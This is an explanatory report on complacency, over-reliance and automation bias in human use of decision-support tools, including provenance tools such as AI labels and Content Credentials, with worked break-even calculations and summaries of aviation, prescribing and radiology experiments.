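# Complacency and over-reliance on automated decision support, and whether provenance tools make human errors more frequent

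## What are complacency, over-reliance and provenance tools?

In the study of automation, complacency means checking a tool less than its error rate warrants. Over-reliance means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong. Both can occur wherever people use software to help them make decisions, such as in a cockpit, on a hospital ward or on a social network. Provenance tools are a fairly new kind of decision-support software that shows people where a picture, a recording or an AI system's answer came from.

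A false post from early 2025 shows how a provenance tool can mislead people without malfunctioning. The post claimed that fire had destroyed the California mansion of the music producer Sean Combs, and it included a real photograph of a different fire, from 2014. A social network that labels AI-generated images would correctly leave this photograph unlabelled. Readers used to seeing labels on fakes may then take the missing label as a sign that the story is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed this post and 23 others to 1,354 people. Those who saw AI labels in use believed false claims with real photographs more often than those who saw no labels.

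People worried about over-reliance on automation before AI labels existed, and the stakes are higher in other settings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes harms from excessive reliance on AI and autonomous systems that range from false legal accusations to death.

### Four claims

The concern breaks down into four linked claims:

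1. The tool prevents some harm.
2. Because the tool usually works, its users check less.
3. Their own judgement weakens.
4. Poor decisions become more frequent overall than they would be without the tool.

Someone using a tool can check less, get worse at checking, and still make fewer mistakes in total, because the tool catches more than the person lets slip. Weaker checking and weaker judgement therefore do not show that people would do better without the tool. Showing that requires a comparison with the unaided baseline, meaning how well the same people do the same task with no tool.

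*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an early experiment on simulated flight in which 80 students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid therefore made students much less watchful, but those who had it still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

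A tool that fails more often can reverse that result. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees each prescribe medicines for nine invented patients. The prescribing software gave no alerts for a third of the patients, correct alerts for a third and wrong alerts for a third. The students made 320 errors with no alerts, 132 with correct alerts and 597 with wrong alerts. Pooling the correct and wrong alerts shows the effect of software that fails for half of patients. The total is 729 errors over 720 cases, or about 1.0 per case, against roughly 0.9 with no alerts. The researchers chose the proportion of wrong alerts to suit their experiment, so the pooled figure doesn't measure how real prescribing systems perform, but it does show that the same human tendency can go with a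 net gain or a net loss.

Neither experiment tests whether judgement weakens with use of a tool. Both compared people with and without a tool over a short series of tasks. To detect a lost skill, a researcher has to test people without the tool after they have used it for some time. A count of errors also doesn't show how bad each one is. Of the nine prescribing errors that Lyell and colleagues planted, a clinical pharmacist rated one as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. A tool could reduce the number of errors and still leave patients worse off if the remaining errors were the lethal ones.

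### The terms, in one setting

The prescribing experiment can illustrate all the basic terms. Each case came with a list of medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. When an alert appeared, the student could remove the medicine or override the alert. Students could consult a standard drug reference throughout, and the researchers told them to believe it if it disagreed with an alert.

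An automated adviser is software that recommends, scores, flags or labels, while a person makes the decision. The deployer is the organisation that puts the software into use, here a hospital.

An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, the software raises no alert about a dangerous medicine, and a student prescribes it. A commission error happens when someone follows wrong advice. For example, an alert warns against a safe medicine, so the student strikes it off and the patient goes without a drug they need. Both are over-reliance because the student has accepted wrong output.

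Under-reliance means rejecting a tool's output when it is correct. Lyell and colleagues found that students overrode the alert and prescribed the dangerous medicine in 8.3% of the cases with correct alerts. They counted these among the omission errors, although the software had flagged the problem. Teaching staff to doubt alerts may reduce over-reliance but lead them to override more correct alerts.

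Complacency and automation bias describe what happens before the mistake. A student is complacent if they stop opening the drug reference even though the alerts are wrong often enough to make the look-up worthwhile. Skipping the look-up would be sensible if the software almost never failed. Automation bias means giving automated output more weight than the evidence supports. It would show most clearly in a student who opens the reference, reads that the medicine is safe, and follows the alert anyway. Lyell and colleagues point to earlier studies in which some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed wrong advice.

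People can also be complacent about a tool without thinking highly of it. Skitka asked the aided students how reliable their monitoring aid was. On average they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Even though they underrated the aid, they did not watch the gauges closely enough to make up for its misses.

Another useful measure is the recovery rate, or how often a person still reaches the right answer when a tool gives wrong advice. When a false alert warned against a safe medicine, the students prescribed it anyway about 36% of the time.

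The terms "complacency" and "automation bias" both grew out of aviation. Safety specialists used "complacency" for crews and controllers who assumed that all was well and did not check. Meanwhile, airlines and regulators had automated much of the flight deck, largely because they blamed many accidents on human error, and computers took over calculating routes and detecting faults. Skitka's group at the University of Illinois at Chicago, working with Kathleen Mosier at NASA's Ames Research Center, suspected that automation was creating new kinds of human error as well as removing old ones. They studied the problem, which they called "automation bias".

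Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested the idea on pilots who flew aircraft with computerised displays. They used "automation bias" to mean both omission and commission errors that occur when people use automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through. This definition is broader than the one above and includes much of what others would call complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, noted that researchers had usually treated the two separately, and it proposed a single model to explain both. Keeping the terms separate is still useful in practice, because a doctor who never opened the drug reference needs a different remedy from one who opened it and disregarded the information in it.

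### Kinds of provenance tool

Provenance is the record of where a piece of content or an answer came from and how it changed. A provenance tool is anything that records, checks or displays that history. Six kinds are relevant to this report.

Signed records are the most elaborate provenance tools. The leading standard, Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft helped found. A camera, editing program or image generator attaches statements to the file about how it made or altered the content, then signs them cryptographically so that later tampering breaks the signature. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, contrasts these records with ordinary photo metadata, which anyone can rewrite. Recent devices from Google, Nikon, Leica and Canon can produce signed records, but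 a screenshot of the content does not carry the record.

A watermark is part of the content itself. Software changes the pixels or sound in ways people can hardly detect, and a matching decoder later reads those changes, often as an identification number that leads to a fuller record. Designers build some watermarks to survive alteration. They make others fragile, so that even a mild edit destroys the mark and shows that someone has changed the file. Visible watermarks, such as a logo across a picture, need no decoder.

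Fingerprinting software computes a short code, called a hash, from a picture or recording and looks for the same code in a database of known items. It adds nothing to the file. The "soft" hashes common in this work stay the same after minor edits. Online services use hash matching to find known harmful or illegal images. Different images can occasionally produce the same hash, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches.

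AI labels, which are visible notices that AI made or altered content, are the provenance tool most people see. A label is only as reliable as the information it is based on. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that most large social networks ask users to declare AI content when they upload it, and usually label the output of their own generators automatically. Several also read C2PA records. Networks could also base labels on detection software, which uses traces in an image to estimate how likely it is that AI produced it, but in 2025 the same researchers found no clear evidence that they were doing so.

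Source citations serve a similar purpose for AI-written text. A chatbot or AI search engine attaches links to the statements in its answer, and the reader can open a page to check whether it supports the statement. Process records are logs of the steps an AI system took to reach a result, such as the searches it ran, the files it opened and the programs it called. Some include the reasoning the system wrote down as it worked.

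Each of these informs a decision that somebody else makes. A picture editor consults a signed record before publishing a photograph, and a journalist may run a watermark decoder on a suspicious video before reporting on it. A fingerprint match helps a moderator decide whether to take an image down. Readers use labels to decide what to believe and citations to decide whether an answer needs checking. A supervisor reads a log before approving an AI system's work. C2PA's explainer of its standard lists several such uses, including helping consumers check media, supplying platforms with data for content decisions, and helping investigators confirm that footage is intact.

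Provenance tools are automated advisers, and people can become complacent about them as they can about any other. Some of their appeal is that people don't have to check for themselves. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also ran focus groups, in which one participant liked labels because "you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not".

### Origin and truth

Provenance tools differ from a prescribing alert in one important way. The alert concerns the very thing the doctor has to decide, whether to give the drug. A provenance tool reports on origin, and the person usually has to decide about something else, most often whether a claim is true. The posts in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey show that the two questions come apart in both directions:

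| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Camera photograph | An officer saved ballots from arson in Vancouver, Washington | Fire consumed Sean Combs's mansion |
| AI-generated image | Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of *Wednesday* | A migrant mob stormed a hospital in Birmingham, England |

Signed records also do not establish that content is true. C2PA (2025) states that checking Content Credentials does not show whether the provenance data is "true", only that it is well formed and has not been tampered with. A valid signature can therefore sit on a false statement about a picture's origin. Even when that statement is accurate, the picture may show a staged scene or carry a caption about some other event. For Young and colleagues, trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts whoever signed it. Similarly, a citation in a text can lead to a page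 that is wrong, and a complete log can record every step towards a wrong answer.

An image's origin can still be evidence about whether a post is true. The strength of that evidence depends on how often AI-generated images accompany false claims rather than true ones. Suppose an invented platform has 1,000 news posts, of which 100 are false. AI-generated images appear in 20 of the false posts and 18 of the true ones, and the platform labels every one of them correctly. A labelled post is then false 53% of the time (20 of 38), so the label is a good reason to check the post more carefully. An unlabelled post is false 8.3% of the time (80 of 962), only slightly below the 10% rate for all posts, so the absence of a label is almost no evidence that a post is true.

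This is why the mansion post doesn't quite fit the standard terms. Höltervennhoff and colleagues call the reader's mistake overreliance, but strictly it isn't, because the tool was correct to leave the photograph unlabelled. No AI made it. The reader inferred too much from the missing label, which is automation bias, and the result was an omission error. Labelling on the invented platform is already perfect, so more accurate labels would not help a reader who makes this mistake. Readers would have to interpret a missing label differently.

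## Why do people stop checking, and when does that raise the error rate?

People usually stop checking a tool without deciding to, because they are busy with something else and the tool seems to be working. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, produced this effect on a desktop flight simulator. Forty people flew four 30-minute sessions, steering by hand and managing the fuel while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions it missed. The share it detected was constant for some participants, either high or low, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

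After about 20 minutes, participants using an automated routine with constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than those using one whose reliability varied. They caught 33% of failures on average, compared with 82% for the other group, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. When monitoring the routine was their only task, people were very good at noticing failures, whether its reliability was constant or varied.

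The participants were therefore able to monitor the routine, but they also had two other tasks where neglect had consequences. An aircraft drifts as soon as the pilot stops steering, while ignoring an automated gauge usually does no harm. People have limited attention, so they tend to focus on the steering.

The result doesn't seem to depend on using novices or on making the automation fail unrealistically often. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, reports that later experiments with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults had the same outcome. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that simple practice does not fix the problem either. It also gives attention a central role in both automation bias and complacency, which could help explain why some people follow wrong advice even with the right information in front of them.

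### Trust grows with use

People also learn to trust a tool from its record. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that something will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and have something to lose. They describe a loop in which people have to rely on a tool to see how it performs, and they trust it more when it performs well. People then monitor the tool less, so their trust can keep growing even if it occasionally fails, because they miss some of the failures.

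Trust also lags behind performance. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault reduced trust most strongly at first, and the effect then faded gradually. An equation with this kind of lag accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation. Trust also holds up better when a tool starts out reliable and later deteriorates than when it starts out unreliable and later improves. Users may therefore keep trusting a tool that performed well in its first months for some time after it becomes less reliable.

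A good record can't fully explain the 1993 result, because some people in the constant-reliability condition worked with a routine that was consistently poor. Predictability seems to matter too. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error. People can learn to work around a constant error, but they have a reason to keep checking a routine whose performance keeps changing.

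A trusting disposition does not reliably predict who will miss failures. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, where the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. This may be because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what a tool can do, though Lee and See say this needs more research.

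Even someone who knows a tool's overall accuracy can trust a particular output too much. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, suggest that people use the tool's reliability as a stand-in for the probability that its current output is right. They thereby ignore the base rate, meaning how common the problem is in the first place. Bayes' rule gives the correct probability that a flagged case is a real problem:

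P(problem | flag) = recall × base rate / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Recall is the share of real problems that a tool flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose a hypothetical tool with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% checks 1,000 prescriptions, 5% of which are dangerous. It correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags 95. The tool is right 90% of the time overall, but only 32% of its flags are correct, while more than 99% of the prescriptions it doesn't flag are safe. Someone who has learned that the tool is "90% accurate" will give its flags far too much weight. Mikhaylova and colleagues proposed this as a theory of over-reliance but had not yet tested the interface they based on it.

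### Checking is hard work

In studies cited by Grier et al. (2003), people rated watching for rare failures as mentally demanding as well as tedious, so someone who stops checking saves effort. Earlier researchers had attributed lapses in this work to drowsiness from having too little to do.

The effort of checking depends on the task. Opening a drug reference takes a minute, but checking an AI system's summary of a long report may mean reading the report. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone. When checking takes about as long as doing the work, a person who checks everything gains little from the tool.

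People who already have an answer may also see no need to search. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which people with access to AI fact-checked significantly less and did worse on medical questions.

An aid that makes checking easier can still lead people to miss errors if it includes a recommended conclusion. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people verify AI-generated answers. Retrieved passages and AI-written explanations both made the work more efficient without lowering overall accuracy. However, the explanations also included a recommended decision, which itself needed checking, and people who relied on the explanations inappropriately missed errors.

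### Shared responsibility

People may check less when they think someone else is responsible for catching mistakes. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 80% of errors. Adding a second, independent reviewer who also catches 80% would raise the total to 96%. But if each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 50%, together they catch 75%, which is less than the first reviewer caught alone. A person working with a tool could relax in the same way.

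It isn't clear how strongly this applies when the partner is a machine. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand control of a pump to either an automatic controller or what they believed was another operator. In both cases, the same automatic controller ran the pump. How trustworthy people thought they appeared to others affected their willingness to delegate to the supposed operator, but not to the machine. One explanation is that people share responsibility with a colleague but feel it remains theirs when they use a machine.

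If that is right, diffused responsibility is a greater danger when several people use the same tool than when one person does. In any case, adding a second person does not reliably remedy automation bias, since *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that the bias affects teams as well as individuals.

### Feeling protected

Risk compensation means taking more risk because you feel protected. It differs from inattention because the person changes what they attempt. For example, an editor with a detection tool might accept pictures from sources they would once have rejected, yet still check each picture as carefully as before.

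Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation, describes a 2012 paper in which the safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones argued that investigators should ask how people perceived and tolerated risk instead of calling them complacent. Some people don't see a danger, while others see it and accept it. Innes-Jones gave the example of working at height, where people may play down the danger because fall protection is in place.

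The important question is how much of the protection people offset by taking more risks. Suppose a harness would cut deaths from 100 to 40 if everyone worked as before. If people work less cautiously and deaths rise to 60, they offset a third of the benefit, or 20 of the 60 lives the harness would have saved. They would offset all of it only if deaths returned to 100. The fall-protection example includes no such figures, so it is evidence that people offset some of the protection, but not of how much.

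Experiments on automated advice give a rough idea of how much changes in people's behavior can offset a tool's benefit, although they measured watching and following advice rather than risk-taking. In Skitka's flight simulation, the offset was partial because students with the aid watched less closely but still did better overall. In the pooled prescribing results from Lyell and colleagues, the offset was larger than the benefit. The size of the offset therefore has to be measured in each setting.

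### Bainbridge's ironies

Writing mainly about continuous-process industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation makes the human part of a job harder as well as smaller. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and also has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

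Operators need skill to take over from automation, and that skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with very few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of watching the automation, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. Operators are also most likely to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than average.

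Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often enough to retrieve it efficiently, and they learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. Later studies have measured skill loss in people who use AI tools at work.

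An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system can't prepare this way and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to write down readings doesn't guarantee attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

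The most serious problem arises when the computer makes better decisions than the person supervising it. A plant installs a computer because it works faster and considers more factors than an operator can, so the operator can't check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that the "human monitor has been given an impossible task", because if human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is hard to see how it can tell which of the computer's decisions to accept.

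Automation can also hide the early signs of a fault. A controller that corrects for a slow leak will hold the readings steady until it can no longer compensate, and by then the operator may have a serious problem and little time to fix it. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She also noted, as a final irony, that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

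*Ironies of Automation* is mainly an argument and contains few measurements of its own. It applies most directly to fast physical processes that a person cannot simply stop. A picture editor who distrusts a tool's verdict can usually hold the picture back while investigating, so having to take over suddenly is less of a concern. The problem of supervising a system that is better than you applies more fully to picture editing. Even if Bainbridge is right about all of this, an automated plant whose rare failures catch its operators unprepared may still be safer than one that people run by hand.

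### How much checking is enough?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to how researchers and investigators used the word "complacency". In a passage quoted by Aerossurance, they wrote that to call behaviour complacent is to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the system's design. A missed failure does not show that someone checked too little, because even a person who divides their attention perfectly cannot look at everything at once and will miss some.

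Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, define complacency as sub-optimal monitoring, which implies that there is an optimum to compare it with. A simple version of that optimum balances the cost of a check against the harm it prevents. Suppose a tool is wrong in a share e of cases, a check catches a share d of those errors, each uncaught error costs L, and each check costs c. Checking a case is worthwhile if:

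e × d × L > c

For example, suppose a check takes one minute and catches 90% of errors, and each uncaught error takes 100 minutes to fix. Checking saves time on average if the tool is wrong more than about 1.1% of the time. A person should therefore check every output of a tool that is wrong once in 50 cases, but could reasonably skip the check if it is wrong once in 200. If errors took ten times as long to fix, checking would be worthwhile even for the more accurate tool.

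Mikhaylova and colleagues note that researchers borrowed a standard for how often an operator should check a continuously changing gauge from the Nyquist–Shannon theorem in signal processing. Under this theorem, you must sample a signal at more than twice its highest frequency to follow it. If a reading can go through a full cycle in ten minutes, the operator has to look more often than every five minutes.

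Too much checking can also harm performance. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse. The operator still made every decision and had to check the computer as well.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best way for people in a multi-task flight simulation to divide their attention, then compared it with data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but their efficiency improved over time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were growing complacent. The 33% detection rate from 1993 shows that people missed failures, but without a similar comparison it can't show that they divided their attention badly.

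Checking a tool's output only some of the time can be sensible, so not every missed error is a personal failing. But people can only choose a sensible rate of checking if they know roughly how often the tool is wrong, and someone who seldom checks has little way of finding out. The person who saves time by not checking is also often not the person who suffers from the error, so a hurried doctor may check less often than would be sensible for the patient.

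Nor does a sensible rate of checking guarantee that people with the tool will beat their unaided baseline.

### The break-even condition

Four quantities are enough for a simple test of whether they do:

- p is the tool's accuracy, or the share of cases in which its advice is right.
- a is the person's accuracy when the advice is right.
- r is the recovery rate, or the person's accuracy when the advice is wrong.
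- u is the unaided baseline, or the person's accuracy without the tool.

The advice is right in a share p of cases and wrong in the remaining 1 − p, so:

aided accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r

The tool helps if this is greater than u. Multiplying out gives p·a + r − p·r > u, and collecting the terms in p gives p(a − r) > u − r. As long as people do better with right advice than with wrong advice, so that a is greater than r, we can divide by a − r:

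p > (u − r) / (a − r)

Suppose people are right 80% of the time on their own, 98% of the time with right advice and 20% of the time with wrong advice. The tool improves their accuracy only if the share of its advice that is right exceeds (0.80 − 0.20) / (0.98 − 0.20), or about 0.77. If people stop checking and are right only 5% of the time with wrong advice, that threshold rises to (0.80 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05), or about 0.81. A tool that is right 78% of the time would then go from slightly helpful to slightly harmful, as its users' accuracy would fall from about 81% to 78%.

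If people always accept the advice, then a is 1 and r is 0, and the condition becomes p > u, so the tool helps if it is more accurate than they are alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes a related point about measurement: people who follow everything a highly accurate system suggests may perform better without having judged any of its advice. If people do as well with wrong advice as they would alone, then r equals u and the threshold is zero. Even a poor tool then won't make them less accurate, though it will take some of their time.

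There is also a limit to how much over-reliance can reduce overall accuracy. Even if users never catch the tool's errors (r = 0), they will be more accurate with the tool than without it as long as it is right more than u/a of the time, which is about 82% in this example.

A low recovery rate does not by itself mean that the tool made people worse. The tool's errors may fall mostly on difficult cases, which people would also have got wrong alone. To see this, split the baseline into u₁, unaided accuracy on the cases where the tool is right, and u₀, unaided accuracy on the cases where it is wrong. The change that the tool brings is then:

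p(a − u₁) − (1 − p)(u₀ − r)

The first term is the gain from right advice, and the second is the loss from wrong advice. The loss depends on how far r falls below u₀, so researchers need to know how people do on the same cases without help.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measured how AI help changed people's accuracy on 122 items for which the AI's confidence was low. The AI was right on 46 and wrong on 76. One form of help, called Top-2 assistance, raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items the AI got right. On the items it got wrong, accuracy was 5.3 points higher with help than without, a difference small enough to be chance. The paper still treats over-reliance as a problem, because direct exposure to the AI's output led people to adopt its wrong answers more often than not.

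The recovery rate also depends on the form of the advice. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters judged whether sentences were factually correct. When the AI's confidence was low, it was right 60% of the time, while unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Showing raters only evidence, search results or a debate left their accuracy unchanged on cases the AI got wrong. Showing them the AI's judgement, reasoning and evidence brought their accuracy to 86% on cases it got right. At that accuracy, raters would need a recovery rate of about 44% on the cases it got wrong to match their unaided performance. An AI that is less accurate than its users can therefore help them if they catch enough of its mistakes.

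Rejecting a tool's advice helps only when the person can tell, better than chance, which advice is wrong. Mikhaylova and colleagues therefore criticise the common idea that people should follow an 80% accurate tool in about 80% of cases. If each question has two possible answers, a person who accepts the tool's answer at random 80% of the time and otherwise picks the opposite will be right 68% of the time, compared with 80% if they always accept.

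### Better tools and lower recovery rates

A more accurate tool gives people fewer errors to find and less reason to look for them. They may then catch a smaller share of the tool's errors but still make fewer mistakes overall. The following invented figures are for 1,000 cases. People again get 98% of cases right when the advice is right, and would make 200 mistakes without a tool.

| | Older tool | Better tool |
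|---|---|---|
| Tool accuracy (p) | 85% | 95% |
| Cases with wrong advice | 150 | 50 |
| Recovery rate (r) | 40% | 10% |
| Wrong advice that people catch | 60 | 5 |
| Mistakes after wrong advice | 90 | 45 |
| Mistakes despite right advice | 17 | 19 |
| Total mistakes | 107 | 64 |

People catch only one in ten of the better tool's errors, compared with four in ten of the older tool's, but they make 43 fewer mistakes in all. An auditor who looked only at the tool's errors would correctly find a sharp decline in human oversight, but that decline doesn't mean people were better off with the older tool.

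The improvement has to be large enough to make up for the lost checking. Suppose the new tool was right 88% of the time instead of 95%, and the recovery rate still fell from 40% to 10%. People would then make about 126 mistakes, more than with the older tool. At that recovery rate, the new tool would have to be right about 90% of the time to match the old one. A deployer who upgrades a tool should therefore measure the recovery rate again instead of assuming that users will behave as before.

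The choice of baseline also matters. If people lose skill after years with a tool, their unaided accuracy drops, which makes the tool look better by comparison. Suppose u falls from 80% to 60%, and the tool is right 70% of the time with a recovery rate of 5%, so aided accuracy is about 70%. Switching the tool off now would lower accuracy, but people would have been more accurate if they had never adopted it. The current baseline is the right one for deciding whether to withdraw a tool at once, while the original baseline shows whether introducing it was a mistake.

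### Unequal costs and unnoticed decline

The break-even condition counts every mistake equally, which is a poor assumption when the mistakes that follow wrong advice are more serious than the ones people make on their own. If an ordinary mistake does one unit of harm and a mistake after wrong advice does k units, the total harm is 200 without a tool and 19 + 45k with the better tool in the table. That tool therefore increases total harm once k is greater than about 4, even though it cuts the number of mistakes by two-thirds.

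A tool that is especially good at catching the most dangerous cases may be worth having even if it slightly increases the number of mistakes. Evaluations should therefore compare total harm rather than the number of mistakes wherever there is a reasonable estimate of harm. The same tool may be worth using in one department but not in another.

A tool that reduces mistakes can also start to increase them if its accuracy drops and nobody notices. Suppose a tool's accuracy falls from 95% to 75% because the cases it receives have changed. If people still catch only 10% of its errors, they will make about 240 mistakes per 1,000 cases, compared with 200 without the tool. If they noticed the decline and caught 40% of its errors, they would make about 165, so the tool would still help.

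When users catch few of a tool's errors, such a decline is hard to see. If the tool is right 95% of the time, it makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and users who catch a tenth of them see five. If its accuracy falls to 75%, it makes 250 errors in 1,000 cases and they see 25. They have seen errors become five times as common, but judging by the errors they caught, they would still estimate its accuracy at 97.5%, which is higher than its true accuracy before the decline.

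Lee and See describe a loop that makes over-reliance worse. People who trust a tool check it less, and their trust is slow to change. In one of their examples, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

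## How often do people follow wrong advice in experiments?

Estimates from experiments range from about 7% of decisions to well over half. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted and what they compared it with. Many experiments use medical cases, where experts can settle the right answer in advance and a planted error can't hurt a patient.

### Wrong advice compared with right advice

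One of the highest estimates comes from Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting the ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

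Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced radiologists, and even among very experienced radiologists it fell from 82% to 46%.

Training gave more protection in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Twenty radiology residents read 15 written reports of invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Half the residents saw a given case with a sound estimate and half with a misleading one, so differences in case difficulty should not affect the comparison. Residents early in their training recommended the right next step 77.3% of the time with sound estimates and 45.3% of the time with misleading ones. On the cancer cases, their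 rate fell from 92% to 48%. Advanced residents' overall rate hardly changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%.

The misleading estimates differed from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points, which may have made them easy for an advanced resident to spot. Advanced residents' median confidence in the misleading estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for early-stage residents. A wrong rating on a mammogram can be a much subtler error, so the two experiments don't necessarily conflict.

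Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional references. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

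Three graders scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who received unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

That average includes three cases in which both groups received the same advice. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group given unaltered recommendations and 76.1% in the group given planted errors. If the planted errors made no difference to the three unaltered cases, physicians in the second group were right in about 62% of the altered ones. Radiologists in the mammography study recovered from wrong advice far less often. The physicians in Pakistan could choose whether to consult the AI, and they had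 other references to check it against.

### The missing baseline

All three experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, and nobody worked unaided, so they don't show whether people would have done better without the tool. The difference between the groups measures how much the AI's errors worsen people's performance, which is useful to someone deciding how much to spend on making the AI more accurate.

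In the mammography study, the suggestions were right for 70% of the 40 test mammograms. The inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, so they must have rated about 62% correctly overall (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%). If they would have rated 55% correctly alone, the suggestions helped them despite the errors, but if they would have rated 70% correctly, the suggestions did harm. The break-even formula can't be used without this unaided accuracy. The result also depends on the proportion of wrong suggestions, which the researchers chose. With 5% wrong instead of 30%, and the same behaviour, the group would have rated about 77% correctly.

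In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) is suitably cautious, treating findings from simulated reading experiments, and from trials that lack the comparison they need, as signals that need further testing. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

Following the wrong advice may have been reasonable. Dratsch and colleagues showed participants ten correct suggestions before the errors began, so a radiologist who trusted the system because of that record was relying on misleading evidence the researchers had supplied. This is over-reliance, but it isn't clearly complacency, because the record gave little reason to check.

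### Experiments in which people also worked alone

Comparison with an unaided baseline confirms that wrong advice can make people less accurate than they would be without it. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026), 223 physicians and nurses judged from photographs whether wounds showed maceration, a softening of the skin caused by moisture. They worked first without help and then with AI recommendations, making 1,338 decisions in all. Wrong recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review that describes the experiment.

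Liu and colleagues also report that correct recommendations raised the probability of an accurate decision "by a factor of ten". That can't be true unless people were right less than 10% of the time on their own. The figure probably refers to odds, in which case correct advice would take someone from being right 50% of the time (odds of 1 to 1) to 91% (odds of 10 to 1).

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine radiologists each read 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each group probably had only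 three people, so the last result is weak evidence that experts are immune to wrong AI advice.

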